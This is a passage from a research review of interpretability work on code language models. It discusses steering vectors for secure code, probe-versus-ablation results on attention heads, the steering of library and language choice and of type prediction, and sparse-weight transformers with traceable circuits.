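| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Adding the vector raised the score in every model, although StarCoder2's gain of 0.9 points is within the uncertainty. Subtracting it lowered the score in four models, including StarCoder2, which fell from 45.5 to 42.2 percent. In Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, subtracting the vector made no clear difference, even though adding it raised the score. On Llama 3.1, a method that uses handwritten rules to force or forbid certain pieces of code reached 59.2 percent, more than steering did, and the two together reached 61.6 percent.

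Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often aware of vulnerabilities while writing them, because activations on insecure code point away from the security vector. In one example, the tokens that did so most strongly belonged to a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method. A direction that responded only to names like `md5` would give the same result. Security is decodable, and the steering results suggest that something in the vector affects the output, but that something may not be security.

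An SAE could break the vector down into features, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did with their probe for truth. If the largest parts were features for `md5` and for placeholders in database queries, "security" would be too broad a name for the vector. Researchers could then steer with each part separately to find out which ones improve the code.

### Probes and attention heads disagree

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared the parts of a model where vulnerabilities in its code can be decoded with the parts where they arise. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The pairs covered five types of vulnerability. Probes on the residual stream distinguished safe from vulnerable programs with 71 to 87 percent accuracy at the best layer for each type.

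They also trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. For each type, they took the 256 heads with the best probes, set each head's output to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one. The rank of a head's probe had almost no correlation with the effect of zeroing the head (between −0.07 and 0.02). For every type, the head with the largest effect was outside the 60 with the best probes.

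This is strong evidence against choosing heads by probe accuracy, but the correlation is near zero partly because Yan and Yao tested only the top quarter of heads. A correlation usually shrinks when a sample excludes the low end. For path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, no head's probe reached 65 percent accuracy, so the ranking may be mostly noise. Removing one head at a time also misses heads that can replace each other.

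The difference mattered for steering. Yan and Yao added a difference-of-means vector at heads chosen either by probe accuracy or by effect. In another method, they added a second vector, for correctness, at heads that affect correctness. Each cell below gives the percentage of programs that were vulnerable, then the percentage that were correct.

| Vulnerability | No steering | Warnings in the prompt | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by effect | Two vectors |
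|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 33 / 73 | 21 / 51 | 34 / 77 | 27 / 54 | 30 / 61 |
| Cross-site scripting | 55 / 90 | 16 / 86 | 53 / 90 | 18 / 78 | 4 / 82 |
| Code injection | 51 / 25 | 25 / 14 | 45 / 25 | 33 / 10 | 37 / 27 |
| Certificate checks | 6 / 41 | 10 / 33 | 10 / 55 | 8 / 61 | 8 / 61 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 65 / 59 | 12 / 16 | 24 / 71 | 20 / 55 | 0 / 94 |

In cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code ends up in a web page, the effect was almost zero or large depending on which heads were chosen. The two-vector method did best on unsafe deserialization, or loading stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code. There it removed every detected vulnerability, and the share of correct programs rose from 59 to 94 percent.

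These results are best cases, because Yan and Yao chose the settings in the table on the same questions they used for testing, and each type has only 51 questions (70 for path traversal). With settings chosen on separate data, the method still beat the unsteered model on four of the five types. A language model judged correctness, although unit test results went in the same direction for the three types that had them. The paper's combined score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones, which can differ from the share that are both correct and safe. If half of the programs are correct and half are safe, the score is 25 percent, but anywhere from 0 to 50 percent of the programs could be both.

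Prompting, which performed best in AxBench, did poorly here. Warnings about common mistakes made the code safer for four of the five vulnerability types, but lowered the share of correct programs for all five. Avoiding a vulnerability is harder than mentioning baseball in an answer, because the model must write a different program that still works. The ranking of methods in AxBench may therefore not apply to code.

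Zeroing a head shows that its output matters, but not what the output contains. An SAE trained on attention outputs could show whether an influential head carries something like "this input comes from a user" or just the name of a library function. That would also help explain why the method fails on path traversal.

### Libraries, languages and types

A model also has to choose a programming language and libraries when the user doesn't name any. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) studied five such choices, including Python versus C++ and the machine-learning libraries PyTorch versus TensorFlow. For each choice, they averaged activations over the last tokens of prompts that asked for one option, did the same for the other, and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. They used half of the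 prompts to choose the best layer and the other half to test the vector.

Without steering, the three models nearly always chose common options such as Python and the numerical library NumPy. In CodeGemma 7B, steering often almost completely determined the choice. It had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and for rarer options such as CuPy, a NumPy-like library for graphics processors. Steering sometimes overrode the prompt even when it asked for the opposite option. At high steering strengths, the output became repetitive or broke off.

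A language model judged only which option each program used, so these results don't show whether the programs worked. The vectors could also represent little more than the word "PyTorch", since one group of prompts contains it and the other doesn't. That hardly matters to someone who only wants PyTorch code, but it does matter for the claim that the model has a compact representation of coding style. An SAE might separate a feature for the library's name from features for the way people write code with it. A researcher could then test whether the features for writing code change the model's choice on their own.

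*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) uses a more controlled contrast. The model fills in a missing type annotation, which states what kind of value a variable holds. The researchers start with a program where the model predicts the right type, then keep editing the code until the prediction is wrong. In one 70-line Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` led the model to predict `Repository`, a made-up type.

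Each pair consists of the original program and the edited one. The researchers record the activation for both at the last token before the prediction, then average the difference over many pairs to get a steering vector. Adding this vector should move the model's prediction back towards the right type. Since the correct type differs between programs, the vector can't just promote one type name.

The vector could still represent several things, such as "use the surrounding code to work out the type" or "ignore unfamiliar names". Breaking it down into SAE features might distinguish these. An easier test uses only the pairs. If a vector built only from renamed variables also corrects errors caused by other edits, it represents more than the effect of strange names.

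### Models trained to have simple circuits

Researchers use SAEs, probes and steering vectors to interpret models trained without interpretability in mind. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described small transformers they had trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few others, so a researcher can follow the connections directly. For simple tasks, the team pruned each model to the smallest part that could still do the task, replacing everything else with its average activation.

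One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the pruned model, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set. When the code creates the set, one attention step copies the variable's name to the token `set`. When the name appears again, a later step finds that token and copies the type back. This circuit shows how the model gets from a variable's name to what the variable holds, which the attribution graph for `scan` did not show.

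These circuits can also be misleading. Replacing a part with its average could hide a contribution that matters only in unusual programs, and a circuit that works on short test prompts may be incomplete for longer code. More importantly, sparse weights make a model less capable for its size. The circuits therefore show how a small, specially trained model can solve a programming task, but a large coding model may solve it differently.
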